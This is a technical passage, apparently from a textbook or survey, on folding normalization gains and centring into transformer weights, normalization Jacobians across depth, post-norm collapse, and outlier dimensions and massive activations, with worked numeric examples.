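We again use $x=(3,1,-1,1)$, with scale $\sqrt2$ and gain $(2,1,1,1)$, and add a LayerNorm bias of $(0,1,0,0)$. The next layer has one row of weights, $w=(3,1,1,0)$, and a bias of 1. LayerNorm returns $(2.83,\,1,\,-1.41,\,0)$, so the next layer outputs 9.07. To fold the gain and centering into $w$, we multiply it elementwise by the gain to get $(6,1,1,0)$, then subtract the mean of these entries, 2, to get $\tilde w=(4,-1,-1,-2)$. The LayerNorm bias contributes $w\cdot(0,1,0,0)=1$, which raises the next layer's bias from 1 to 2. The folded row gives $\tilde w\cdot x=10$, and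 the output is $10/\sqrt2+2=9.07$, as before.

Normalization divides every coordinate by the same number, so the division can come after the matrix multiplication. *LLM Inference Acceleration via Efficient Operation Fusion* (2025) uses this in hardware, where one unit multiplies the input by the folded matrix while another computes the scale.

The normalization before an attention branch feeds the query, key and value matrices, so all three must absorb the gain. (Attention compares one token's query with another token's key to decide how much of the second token's value to copy.) *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) uses this folding to treat RMSNorm followed by attention as a projection onto the unit sphere followed by attention with different weights.

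TransformerLens, an open-source library for interpretability research, can perform the fold when it loads a model, through an option called `fold_ln`. According to the documentation of its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module, the function creates bias vectors for models such as GPT-Neo that have none on their queries, keys and values, so that the LayerNorm bias can be folded into them. For RMSNorm, users should switch off both the bias folding and the centring. RMSNorm has no bias, and it does not subtract the mean of its input, so centring the next matrix would change the model's output.

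Attention weights sum to one, so the part of the LayerNorm bias that goes into the values adds the same constant to the attention branch's output at every token. TransformerLens moves this constant into the branch's output bias.

Folding is exact in real arithmetic but slightly changes the rounding. The model card for open-machine's *gemma 4 E2B FlashNorm*, a folded version of a Google model, reports that the identity holds to about $10^{-16}$ in 64-bit arithmetic and that no logit changed by more than 0.00056 in 32-bit arithmetic.

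### Centring the matrices that write to the stream

We can also remove the mean before it enters the residual stream. The stream is the sum of an embedding and branch outputs, so if every term has mean zero, the stream does too, and LayerNorm's centring step has no effect.

In the example, let $x$ be the sum of an embedding $(1,2,0,-1)$ and a branch output $(2,-1,-1,2)$, each with mean 0.5. Centring them separately gives $(0.5,\,1.5,\,-0.5,\,-1.5)$ and $(1.5,\,-1.5,\,-1.5,\,1.5)$, which sum to $(2,0,-2,0)$, the centred version of $x$. The root mean square of this vector is $\sqrt2$, the same as the standard deviation of $x$, so applying RMSNorm to it gives the same result as applying LayerNorm to $x$.

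The centring projection $P$ can be folded into the weights by replacing each branch's output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ with $PW_{\text{out}}$, applying $P to its output bias, and centring every vector in the embedding tables. This doesn't change what the branches compute, because each one receives the stream through a LayerNorm that would subtract the mean anyway. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu et al., 2023) uses this method to show that any pre-norm transformer with LayerNorm is equivalent to one with RMSNorm.

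Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, extended the idea to arbitrary networks. They trace the input of each LayerNorm back through additions and multiplications by constants. If every path ends at a linear layer or at an output that already has mean zero, centring those linear layers makes the LayerNorm's centring redundant. A nonlinear operation along a path, such as a ReLU, prevents the centring from being folded into the weights.

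By this strict test none of GPT-2's 25 LayerNorms qualifies, because the skip connections always provide a path back to the embedding, which Guo and colleagues don't count as a linear layer. Adding one centring step after the embedding makes all 25 qualify, and the same holds for OPT. In VMamba, an image model with a different architecture, only 36 of 51 qualify even with extra steps. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm in this way cut total running time by 2% to 12% in the language models Guo and colleagues timed. The equivalence can fail during training, because dropout (randomly zeroing coordinates) gives the stream a nonzero mean again.

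The conversion also assumes that nobody adds anything else to the residual stream. If a researcher injects a vector with a nonzero mean, the original LayerNorm removes that mean, but the substituted RMSNorm does not. TransformerLens avoids the problem because the layer that remains after folding still centres its input before dividing.

### The scalar that remains

After folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm only divide each token's vector by one input-dependent number. Batch normalization folds away entirely, because a deployed model uses averages fixed during training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the model must still perform LayerNorm's division every time it runs. They replace the scale with a constant, which changes the model's function and requires further training.

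After folding, the normalization layer has the Jacobian derived earlier for unit gain, an orthogonal projection divided by the scale. This is $\tfrac1\sigma(P-uu^\top)$ for LayerNorm and $\tfrac1r(I-uu^\top)$ for RMSNorm. In the example with gain $(2,1,1,1)$, folding makes both non-zero singular values 0.707, and the direction missing from LayerNorm's output for every token becomes $\mathbf 1$ instead of $1/\gamma$. The next matrix now applies the uneven stretching, so for LayerNorm the Jacobian from the stream to that matrix's output is still $\tfrac1\sigma W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)(P-uu^\top)$.

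### Comparing weights across layers

Folding is useful mainly because it lets a researcher multiply weights from different layers and interpret the product. Suppose an MLP neuron in an early layer adds a multiple of $o=(0,1,1,2)$ to the stream, and the row $w=(3,1,1,0)$ from the example belongs to a neuron in a later layer. The product of the unfolded weights is $w\cdot o=2$, which suggests that the first neuron excites the second. The folded row gives $\tilde w\cdot o=-6$, so the direct connection is inhibitory. Centring alone changes the product from $2$ to $-3$, and the gain then doubles it. In large models the gain probably matters more than centring, because little of the stream usually lies along $\mathbf 1$.

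Elhage and colleagues use such products to describe paths through several layers, up to the normalization scales along each path. They also note that the first normalization in their models acts directly on the embeddings. A researcher can therefore apply it once to every entry in the embedding table, including the scale, and then ignore it.

The product of folded weights still leaves out the derivative of the scale. For the token $x=(3,1,-1,1)$, dividing $-6$ by the scale gives a slope of $-4.24$. The true slope is

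$$\frac{\tilde w^\top(I-uu^\top)\,o}{\sigma}=\frac{-6+2.5}{\sqrt2}=-2.47 .$$

The folded weights overstate the inhibition by about 70% at this token, because $o$ has a radial part that also changes the scale. They give the frozen-scale Jacobian exactly, but the full Jacobian also depends on the token's vector.

### Folding the final norm into the unembedding

The same algebra applies to the last normalization and the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, define an effective readout vector $u_t$ for each vocabulary entry $t$. It is row $t$ of $W_U$ multiplied by the final gain and, for LayerNorm, centred. The logit is then

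$$z_t=\frac{u_t^\top x_L}{\sigma(x_L)}+\text{constant},$$

where $\sigma(x_L)$ is the final scale and the constant comes from the biases. At a given token all the readout vectors share one scale, so the scale can't change which of two entries has the larger $u_t^\top x_L$.

Murphy and Brostow used these effective readout vectors to compare 23 language models from five families. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same 1,456 words, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score 0 on average and identical ones score 1. The vectors alone scored 0.64 for models from different families. Pulling them back to a late layer through a Jacobian averaged over many texts raised the score to 0.78.

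For image classifiers, they left the final LayerNorm inside the Jacobian. They describe the two conventions as equal to first order up to the factor $1/\sigma$, but the conventions also differ by the radial projection. This projection removes a component of $u_t$ of length $|z_t|/\sqrt d$, where $z_t$ excludes the constant, so the difference is largest for the classes with the most extreme logits.

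TransformerLens can also subtract the mean unembedding vector from each unembedding vector. This mean is over the vocabulary, whereas LayerNorm's is over the coordinates of one vector. The subtraction shifts all the logits at a given position by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. It also removes the part of each component's contribution that is the same for all logits.

Folding the gain also makes the choice of axes in the stream arbitrary. In a pre-norm RMSNorm model with its gains folded, one can rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the weights without changing any output. Few other invertible linear maps can be undone this way. Murphy and Brostow prove that if $n$ is RMSNorm without gain or $\varepsilon$, and $M$ and $T$ are invertible matrices, then $n(Mh)=T\,n(h)$ for every nonzero $h$ only if $M$ is a rotation or reflection times a constant.

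### Architectures that resist folding

In a post-norm model, the output of each normalization goes both to the next branch and to the skip path, which carries it past that branch to the next addition. The branch's first matrix can absorb the gain, but the skip path has no matrix. If the skip path carried the vector without its gain, the next normalization would have to compensate, and the theorem of Murphy and Brostow rules this out for RMSNorm unless all the gains have the same absolute value. If a normalization's output goes only to the unembedding, the unembedding matrix can absorb the gain.

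Centring has the same problem. Guo and colleagues count 24 of the 25 LayerNorms in BERT, a post-norm model, as foldable without extra steps, but they leave out the gain and bias. With gain $(2,1,1,1)$ and no bias, the LayerNorm output in the running example is $(2.83,\,0,\,-1.41,\,0)$, whose mean is 0.35. The skip path carries this mean into the next LayerNorm, so centring the branch's output matrix isn't enough to give that LayerNorm a zero-mean input.

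**Norms on a branch's output.** TransformerLens describes OLMo 2 as a post-norm architecture, with an RMSNorm after attention and after the MLP and none before them. The arrangement differs from the original post-norm design because the RMSNorm acts on the branch output before the addition:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+N\big(F_l(x_l)\big).$$

The branch's last matrix can't absorb the gain, because the layer would then compute its scale from a vector that already includes the gain. Suppose the matrix outputs $(3,1,-1,1)$ and the gain is $(2,1,1,1)$. The correct result is $(3.46,\,0.58,\,-0.58,\,0.58)$. Applying the gain first and normalizing $(6,1,-1,1)$ gives $(1.92,\,0.32,\,-0.32,\,0.32)$, which has the right direction but only 55% of the length. This ratio varies between tokens, so no constant can correct the error. The library therefore switches folding off for OLMo 2. A researcher can still analyse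 $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W_{\text{out}}$ as the matrix that writes to the stream, as long as the scale is computed from the output of the original $W_{\text{out}}$.

Gemma 3 applies a norm to the input and output of each branch, for a total of four per layer according to the software project Forgather. Only the two input norms fold in the usual way. Gemma 3 stores each gain as an offset from one, so folding a gain means multiplying by one plus the stored value.

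The scale of an output norm depends on the branch output alone, which can be much smaller than the stream. In *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)*, Patil, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained late MLP layers with approximate gradients built from closed-form RMSNorm Jacobians. They found that in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, the root mean square of the MLP output varied so much on unusual tokens that dividing by it could sharply amplify the gradient. To prevent this, they treated any value below 0.5 as 0.5.

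**Norms on queries and keys.** Some models normalize each query and key after the projection and then apply rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let $x$ and $y$ be the attention inputs at positions $m$ and $n$, $r_q$ and $r_k$ the scales of the query and key, and $\Gamma_q$ and $\Gamma_k$ their gains as diagonal matrices. Up to a constant factor, the attention score is

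$$\frac{1}{r_q\,r_k}\,(W_Qx)^\top\,\Gamma_q\,R_{n-m}\,\Gamma_k\,(W_Ky),$$

where $R_{n-m}$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. $W_Q$ can't absorb $\Gamma_q$, because $r_q$ depends on $W_Qx$. Nor can $\Gamma_q$ move past the rotation to merge with $\Gamma_k$, unless the gain is equal within each rotated pair. For example, applying the gain $(2,1)$ to $(1,1)$ and then rotating by 90 degrees gives $(-1,2)$, while rotating first gives $(-2,1)$. A researcher can still multiply out the matrices in the formula, but needs a separate product for each distance.

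The number of extra scales depends on the design. An attention branch splits its queries, keys and values among several heads that work in parallel. *SwiftQK* (2026) distinguishes a layerwise version, with one scale for the full query vector, from a headwise version, with one scale per head. In the layerwise version, changing one head's query also rescales the queries of all the other heads.

Query and key norms can also make an earlier scale unnecessary. The output of RMSNorm doesn't depend on the length of its input (apart from $\varepsilon$), so dividing by a scale before a projection with no bias doesn't change the normalized result. Gemma 4 normalizes values as well as queries and keys, so once the projections have absorbed the gain of the pre-attention norm, that norm's division is redundant. open-machine removed the division and found that no logit changed by more than 0.00068, close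 to the maximum change of 0.00056 from folding alone. Gemma 3 normalizes only queries and keys, so its values still depend on the pre-attention scale.

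## The normalization Jacobian inside a transformer block and across depth

In a transformer, each normalization layer works alongside a skip connection. Differentiating the two update rules, with $J_F$ for the Jacobian of the branch and $J_N$ for that of the normalization, gives the Jacobian of a whole block:

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad \frac{\partial x_{l+1}}{\partial x_l}=I+J_F\,J_N \qquad\qquad \text{post-norm:}\quad \frac{\partial x_{l+1}}{\partial x_l}=J_N\,(I+J_F)$$

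In a pre-norm block, a small change to the input reaches the next layer by two routes. The identity term carries the whole change forward, while the branch receives only the part left after the projection, divided by the scale. In a post-norm block, both routes pass through $J_N$.

Under LayerNorm, adding the radial change $(0.1,0,-0.1,0)$ to the vector $x=(3,1,-1,1)$ makes the centred vector 5% longer. In a pre-norm block, the branch receives the same input as before, so the stream leaves the block with exactly this change. In a post-norm block whose branch always outputs zero, the change disappears. Otherwise, the post-norm block removes the part of the change that lies along the sum of the stream and the branch output.

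A radial change in a pre-norm model does not stay radial. Suppose that in two coordinates the stream is $(10,0)$, the change is $(1,0)$ and the next branch adds $(0,5)$. The stream now points along $(10,5)$, and only 80% of the change's squared length lies in that direction. The next RMSNorm projects out that component but keeps the other 20%, because a longer early stream reduces the relative weight of what later branches add. The final normalization before the unembedding also projects every change.

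Multiplying the block Jacobians gives the response across many blocks. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, expands the pre-norm product as

$$\prod_k (I+J_k)=I+\sum_k J_k+(\text{products of two or more } J_k),\qquad J_k=J_F\,J_N .$$

The post-norm product has no bare identity term. Its only term without a branch Jacobian is the product of all the normalization Jacobians.

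The identity term does not guarantee that a gradient avoids vanishing, because the other terms can cancel it. In Emadi's counterexample, the stream is a single number and the blocks alternately add and subtract a fixed fraction of it. If the fraction is one half, every pair of blocks multiplies a change by $1.5\times0.5=0.75$, so about a thousandth of the change remains after 48 blocks.

### Stream growth and the shrinking branch response

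The branch term $J_FJ_N$ contains the inverse of the normalization scale. In a pre-norm transformer, the residual stream grows as branches add to it, so later branches respond less to a change of fixed size.

At initialization, the stream grows because the branch outputs are random and nearly perpendicular to it, so their squared lengths add to its own. Xiong and colleagues prove that after $l$ layers the expected squared length lies between $(1+\tfrac{l}{2})d$ and $(1+\tfrac{3l}{2})d$. The length therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt l$, reaching between 5 and 8.5 times its starting value after 48 layers. For networks with only MLP branches, Everett derives a mean square of $1+l/2$ after $l$ blocks and measures a slope of 0.51. After 384 blocks the root mean square is about 14.5, so a fixed change to the stream changes the last branch's input about 7% as much as the first's.

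Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in the trained GPT-2 XL, which compounds to a factor of about 8.3 over 48 layers. This total is close to the range for an untrained model, but more of the growth comes late. Halfway through, growth of 4.5% per layer gives a factor of 2.9, while the bounds at initialization give 3.6 to 6.1. Everett found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small and Medium, where training made the stream grow faster, mostly in the final blocks.

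Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, used optimal control theory to study trained models. For pre-norm models trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), they could only show that the average size of the final stream's entries grows at most exponentially with depth. Normalizing each branch's output as well, as Gemma 3 does, gives a bound that is linear in depth. These are upper bounds, so the first does not show that growth is actually exponential.

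In GPT-2 XL, then, a fixed change perpendicular to the stream has about an eighth of the effect on the last branch's input that it has on the first's. A change that grows in proportion to the stream keeps the same effect. (A few tokens have vectors far longer than the rest, and the branches respond to changes in those tokens even less.)

A smaller response at the input does not by itself show that later branches matter less, because training can give them larger weights. The stream's growth rate suggests that training does this. To produce 4.5% growth, a layer's contribution would need to be about 30% as long as the stream if it were perpendicular to the stream, but only 4.5% as long if it were parallel. In either case, later layers write longer vectors than earlier ones, even though their normalized inputs are not longer.

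The combined size of $J_F$ and $J_N$ is what matters. Everett measures it with the branch-to-skip ratio, which is the Frobenius norm of the branch term (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by that of the identity. In untrained pre-norm networks, the ratio falls roughly as $1/\sqrt l$. In both trained GPT-2 models, the ratio for the MLP branches also fell with depth, so larger weights did not fully offset the growth in the residual stream's norm.

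As the ratio falls, a block's Jacobian approaches the identity. Everett cites measurements by Sun and colleagues (2025) that show this in trained pre-norm language models, whose deep layers can also be removed one at a time with little loss of performance. A block close to the identity barely disturbs a gradient, but it also computes little and so wastes depth.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, computed exact Jacobians for the parts of a trained language model's blocks. Attention and the MLP amplified small changes, while normalization and the skip connections counteracted the amplification.

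### Gradient size at initialization

Xiong and colleagues began this line of analysis with the problem that post-norm transformers needed a warm-up, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises from almost zero. Their post-norm model, trained with Adam on German–English translation, reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of about 34 with warm-up and only 8.45 without it.

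They traced the problem to the inverse scale. In a model with $L$ layers, they bounded the gradient of the last MLP's output matrix as follows:

$$\text{post-norm: } O\!\left(d\sqrt{\ln d}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } O\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{L}}\right)$$

A gradient flowing back from the loss first passes through the last normalization, whose Jacobian is inversely proportional to the length of its input. In a pre-norm model that length grows as $\sqrt L$, which accounts for the extra factor of $1/\sqrt L$ in the gradient. In a post-norm model the earlier normalizations keep the length constant, so the factor does not appear.

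The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and single-head attention that weights all tokens equally. Measurements on ordinary translation models at initialization agreed with its result. As the encoder and decoder grew from 6 to 14 layers each, the gradient norm stayed near 1.6 in the post-norm models and fell in the pre-norm ones. Within a six-layer post-norm model, gradients were largest near the output, so a learning rate that suited the early layers was too high for the late ones. The pre-norm model's gradients were nearly even across layers, and it reached a BLEU score of about 34 without warm-up.

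### Everett's ablation of the projection

The inverse scale explains the size of these gradients. A gradient can also lose directions, and the projection is an obvious possible cause, since a post-norm model applies it to every path at every block. Everett tested this in residual networks of width 256, with random weights and no attention. Each branch had two square matrices separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

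The outcome measure was the effective rank of the Jacobian from the network's input to its output. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are scaled to sum to 1. It is 256 for a matrix with 256 equal singular values and near 1 for a matrix dominated by one singular value.

With normalization at the input or output of each branch, the effective rank fell at first and then levelled off. With post-norm, it collapsed towards zero with depth, at the same rate as in a network without normalization. The unnormalized network has no projections, so something else must be able to cause the collapse.

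Everett then put an RMSNorm at the input of every branch and varied only the operation after the addition:

| Operation after the addition | Divides by the scale | Direction deleted | Effective rank as depth grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | none | levels off |
| Mean subtraction | no | $\mathbf 1$ | levels off |
| Rescaling with its gradient stopped | yes | none | collapses |
| RMSNorm | yes | radial | collapses |
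| LayerNorm | yes | $\mathbf 1$ and radial | collapses |

The third row is RMSNorm with its frozen-scale Jacobian, so comparing it with the fourth isolates the effect of the projection. Across depths from 48 to 384 blocks and several weight and branch scales, the two effective ranks differed by at most 0.0039 of the width. This is $1/256$, the fraction lost by removing one direction, and the largest difference occurred where the rank was nearly full.

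A product of projections can have nearly full effective rank even when each layer deletes a different direction. Everett multiplied up to 384 projections, choosing the deleted directions by a random walk on the sphere. The effective rank stayed above 99% of the width in most settings and fell to 98% in the worst. In a plane, for example, projecting onto a line removes one dimension, but projecting that line onto another line 30 degrees away only shortens vectors by 13%. The second projection removes another dimension only if the two lines are exactly perpendicular.

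Dividing by a number cannot lower the effective rank either, because it scales every singular value by the same factor. The rescaling causes the collapse indirectly. The matrices and the ReLU in each branch weaken some directions more than others, and in a pre-norm network the growing stream reduces the influence of each successive branch. Post-norm resets the stream to the same size at every block, so each branch keeps its full influence and the weakening accumulates. At 384 blocks, the summed branch Jacobians had 14 times the norm of the identity in the post-norm network and 2.4 times in the pre-norm one.

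This also explains why a network without normalization collapses at the same rate. Multiplying the input of a ReLU branch without biases by a positive constant doesn't change the branch's Jacobian, so the growing stream does not reduce the branch's influence. The Jacobians of that network and of a post-norm network with a stopped gradient differ only by a scalar factor, so they have the same effective rank.

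The rank at initialization predicted which networks could learn to classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Pre-norm networks learned at every depth and weight scale tested. Post-norm networks with standard weights reached 18% accuracy at depth 192 and chance accuracy (10%) at depth 384. Everett calls this a coarse test because even a shallow network does well on the task.

Results at initialization may not carry over to trained models, where the gains have moved away from one and the weights of different blocks depend on each other. Everett's explanation treats the branch Jacobians of different blocks as unrelated. They were unrelated in GPT-2 Small and Medium before training. After training, the Jacobians of the MLP branches had average cosine similarities of 0.18 in Small and 0.15 in Medium, and their sum was about twice as large as it would be if they were unrelated. Nobody has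 repeated the projection ablation on these trained models.

### The projection and post-norm collapse

Everett cites Emadi's work as a source of the idea that the projections cause the loss of rank, but the revised version of Emadi's paper makes a weaker claim. It describes the Jacobian of LayerNorm as "projection-like" and shows that the post-norm product lacks the identity term. It also states that the product of the normalization Jacobians shrinks geometrically if the largest gain divided by the scale stays below one by a fixed margin at every block. This condition concerns the inverse scale and would be the same without any projection.

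The full Jacobian need not shrink when this product does. In Everett's post-norm networks with standard weights, the mean square after each addition is about 1.5 at initialization. Over 48 blocks, the normalization Jacobians alone would shrink a change by a factor of about 17,000. But in each block, $I+J_F$ multiplies the squared length of a random change by 1.5 on average, which cancels this shrinkage. Emadi accordingly limits the result to the normalization term and does not test whether the condition holds in practice.

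Emadi also trained models of 774 million parameters for 2,000 steps. All three pre-norm runs reached a loss of about 4.5, while one post-norm run reached 4.98 and the other two stalled near 7.67. In the stalled runs, the gradients in the first 34 of 36 blocks were at most 0.000007, compared with 0.04 in the last block. These are weight gradients, and they don't show which part of the Jacobian is responsible.

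*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies such failures directly. In the paper, "rank collapse" means that the vectors of different tokens become nearly identical, which is different from a drop in the rank of one token's Jacobian. Attention starts the collapse because at initialization it roughly averages the preceding tokens. Subtracting this average from the attention weights removed most of the growth in similarity. Pre-norm slows the collapse because the growing residual stream dilutes what each later attention branch adds.

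Training can make the tokens distinct again only if a gradient reaches the early layers. For a fully collapsed post-norm model, Wang and colleagues bound the factor by which the gradient norm changes over one branch and its normalization:

$$c=\alpha\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert y\rVert},$$

where $y$ is the vector entering the normalization and $\alpha$ measures how much the skip path and the branch together amplify the gradient. In a 48-layer model trained at a learning rate of 0.0008, collapse came at about step 2,644. The vectors entering the normalizations grew sharply, $\alpha$ stayed below 2.5, and $c$ fell below one at most of the layers they measured. Gradients in the early layers dropped by orders of magnitude within ten steps. A 48-layer model has 96 such stages, and a factor of 0.8 at each would leave less than a billionth of the gradient.

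At a learning rate of 0.0006, the same model trained stably for 40,000 steps. Wang and colleagues do not say what sets off the sudden rise in similarity, so the shrinking gradient explains why the model failed to recover but not why the rise happened when it did.

They mention that both the inverse scale and the projection can shrink the gradient, but they analyse only the inverse scale. Because they leave out the projection, their formula for $c$ is an upper bound. The true gradient could be much smaller if the incoming gradient pointed mostly along $y$. Everett's ablation doesn't rule this out, because it measured the rank of a Jacobian, not the direction of a particular loss gradient.

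An experiment on the scale itself also supports this. Trochelmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer post-norm model at a high learning rate and saw the variance of the stream rise together with the similarity of its tokens. Multiplying each branch output by a small constant reversed both increases. Their method, KiteNorm, penalizes variance above one before a normalization and adds a second normalization inside each block. In one comparison, it reached a perplexity of 19.1 (lower is better), against 20.2 for a tuned pre-norm model and 24.8 for ordinary post-norm. KiteNorm keeps every post-norm projection, so the projections alone can't explain why ordinary post-norm performs worse in models of this size. KiteNorm changes several things at once, so its gain doesn't isolate the effect of the inverse scale.

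The claims therefore conflict less than they appear to. All the evidence on collapse concerns the inverse scale and the relative size of the branches. The projection's only measured effect is a negligible one on the Jacobian's rank, and no one has measured how the projection affects the gradients of a collapsing model.

### Why one direction can still be decisive

Effective rank depends only on the singular values, not on their directions. Deleting any one of 256 equal singular values lowers it from 256 to 255. But an interpretability researcher usually asks about one particular change, and the effect of normalization on that change depends on how much of it lies along the residual stream vector.

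If a change has cosine similarity $\rho$ to the stream, RMSNorm's projection leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its length. This fraction is about 99.8% for a random change in 256 dimensions, 95% for a cosine of 0.3, 44% for a cosine of 0.9, and zero for a change exactly along the stream. This matters particularly for gradient-based attribution because it works with pieces of the stream.

Training also depends on a particular direction, the direction of the loss gradient. The derivative of the scale, which produces the projection, made almost no difference to rank in Everett's networks, yet *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* found the derivatives of the mean and variance important for training. Both results can hold because the full Jacobian deletes only a single direction, but the gradient can have a component along it. If the scale is frozen, that component stays in the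 gradient and lengthens the vector entering the normalization, as if a longer vector would raise the logit of the correct word. In the real model the longer vector gives the same output, so that part of the update has no effect.

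## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In many trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. A value that large determines the normalization scale almost by itself and turns the radial direction towards its own coordinate, so it changes both the rescaling and the projection in the normalization Jacobian.

### What one huge coordinate does

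Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is 300 and each of the others is 1 or −1. The mean square is $(300^2+4095)/4096\approx22.97$, so RMSNorm with unit gain divides the vector by about 4.79. Without the outlier, it would divide by 1.

An ordinary coordinate holds almost none of the vector's length, so the projection barely affects a change to it. The coordinate's response is $1/4.79\approx0.209$, about a fifth of what it would be without the outlier. The outlier holds 95.6% of the squared length, so the projection removes 95.6% of the response in the outlier's own coordinate. This leaves $0.209\times0.0435\approx0.009$, about 1/23 of the ordinary response.

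The outlier also changes the other coordinates, because raising it raises the scale that divides them:

| Input change of 1 in | Response in the same coordinate | Combined length of the response in all other coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary coordinate | 0.209 | 0.0007 |
| The outlier | 0.009 | 0.043 |
| The outlier, with the scale frozen | 0.209 | 0 |

Each of the other 4,095 coordinates moves by less than 0.001, but together these changes make up 96% of the squared length of the response. Raising the outlier by 10%, from 300 to 330, raises its own output only from 62.6 to 62.8 but shrinks every other output by 9%. A frozen-scale Jacobian instead gives a large response at the outlier and none elsewhere.

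Deleting the outlier is too large a change for the linear approximation to be accurate. The full Jacobian predicts that the outlier's output will fall from 62.6 to 59.9 and that the other outputs will grow in magnitude from 0.21 to 0.41. The outlier's output actually falls to zero, and the other outputs grow to a magnitude of 1.

### A small gain on the outlier

The gain on such a coordinate is often tiny. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined a 24.6-billion-parameter model in which one coordinate was large at nearly every token. That coordinate's gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1.

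If the outlier in the example has a gain of 0.005, its output drops from 62.6 to 0.31, close to the 0.21 of the other coordinates. The derivative of that output with respect to its own input drops to 0.000045. The gain is applied after the division, so the outlier's effect on the other coordinates stays the same. Almost all of its influence on the next branch now comes through its effect on the scale.

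This allows a network to control the size of the vector that RMSNorm passes on. With unit gains the output's root mean square is always 1. With a gain of 0.005 on the outlier, it is 0.21 when the outlier is 300, 0.54 when it is 100, and 1 when it is zero. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling and prove a general bound. If the outlier holds a fraction $q$ of the vector's length, and its gain is at most $\kappa$ times the largest gain $\gamma_{\max}$, the output's root mean square is at most

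$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{1-q^2+\kappa^2q^2}.$$

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations differ

An outlier dimension has large values at most tokens. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found such dimensions by looking for coordinates whose LayerNorm gain and bias were both unusual in at least half of a model's layers. BERT-base had two, and up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in them. In the related model RoBERTa, zeroing the gain and bias of one such dimension in all 12 layers changed only 24 numbers but raised the loss from 1.99 to 5.23. Doing the same to an ordinary dimension gave a loss of 2.03 on average. But when both of BERT's outliers were removed before fine-tuning, the model lost less than three points on every task.

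BERT is post-norm, so its LayerNorm output is the residual stream, and an extreme gain or bias can create an outlier in it. In a pre-norm model, the attention and MLP branches write the outlier into the stream, and the next normalization can suppress it with a small gain.

*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked the BERT outliers to how often tokens occur in the training data. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many newer models favour frequent words. The remaining dimensions can outweigh these outliers when the context calls for a rarer word. Most of these last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so a researcher has to identify the outliers separately for the final normalization.

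Massive activations occur at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* for values with magnitudes above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. One example from LLaMA2-7B has four among some 40,000 values, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2. They occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

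The two larger values have a ratio of 1.69 and the two smaller ones 1.68, which suggests that each pair belongs to one token. If so, the larger pair gives its token a scale of about 48, roughly 100 times that of an ordinary token. The two coordinates make up about 74% and 26% of that token's squared length. The projection therefore leaves 26% of the response in the larger coordinate and 74% in the smaller one, a much weaker cancellation than with a single outlier. It removes a proportional increase in both coordinates, but a change in their ratio can pass through.

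Sun, Chen and colleagues also identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Qiu and colleagues found an overlap in Qwen3-235B, where coordinate 1423 has a massive activation at the first token and is also large at most other tokens. The gpt-oss models have outlier dimensions but no massive activations.

Because normalization handles each token separately, a massive activation weakens the Jacobian only at its own token. An outlier dimension weakens it almost everywhere.

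### How trained models produce and use massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to one or two early blocks, usually MLPs. The MLP in a Llama model computes two projections of its input, passes one through a smooth gating function and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate before applying its last matrix. At the tokens in question the gating function returns its input almost unchanged, so the output is roughly quadratic in the normalized input $h$. For a few output coordinates it is approximately

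$$\lambda\,(s^\top h)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is very large and the unit vector $s$ is nearly the same for all of them. An input that points along $s$ therefore makes all of these coordinates large at once. The values stay in the stream until blocks near the end of the network add nearly opposite ones.

The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention branch applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map moves the token's vector towards $s$, whatever the token is. In all seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first. Mao, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, 2026) narrowed the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input, whose position is fixed for each model.

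After normalization, tokens with massive activations have nearly identical vectors with only a few large coordinates. Their keys are therefore also nearly constant, so attention heads can learn to attend to them regardless of the text. A token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention in this way is called an attention sink, and it is usually the first token in the sequence.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B made the perplexity infinite, while replacing them with their averages left it at 5.47. Zeroing them greatly reduces the token's scale, so its other coordinates become around 100 times larger after normalization, and its key and value vectors change.

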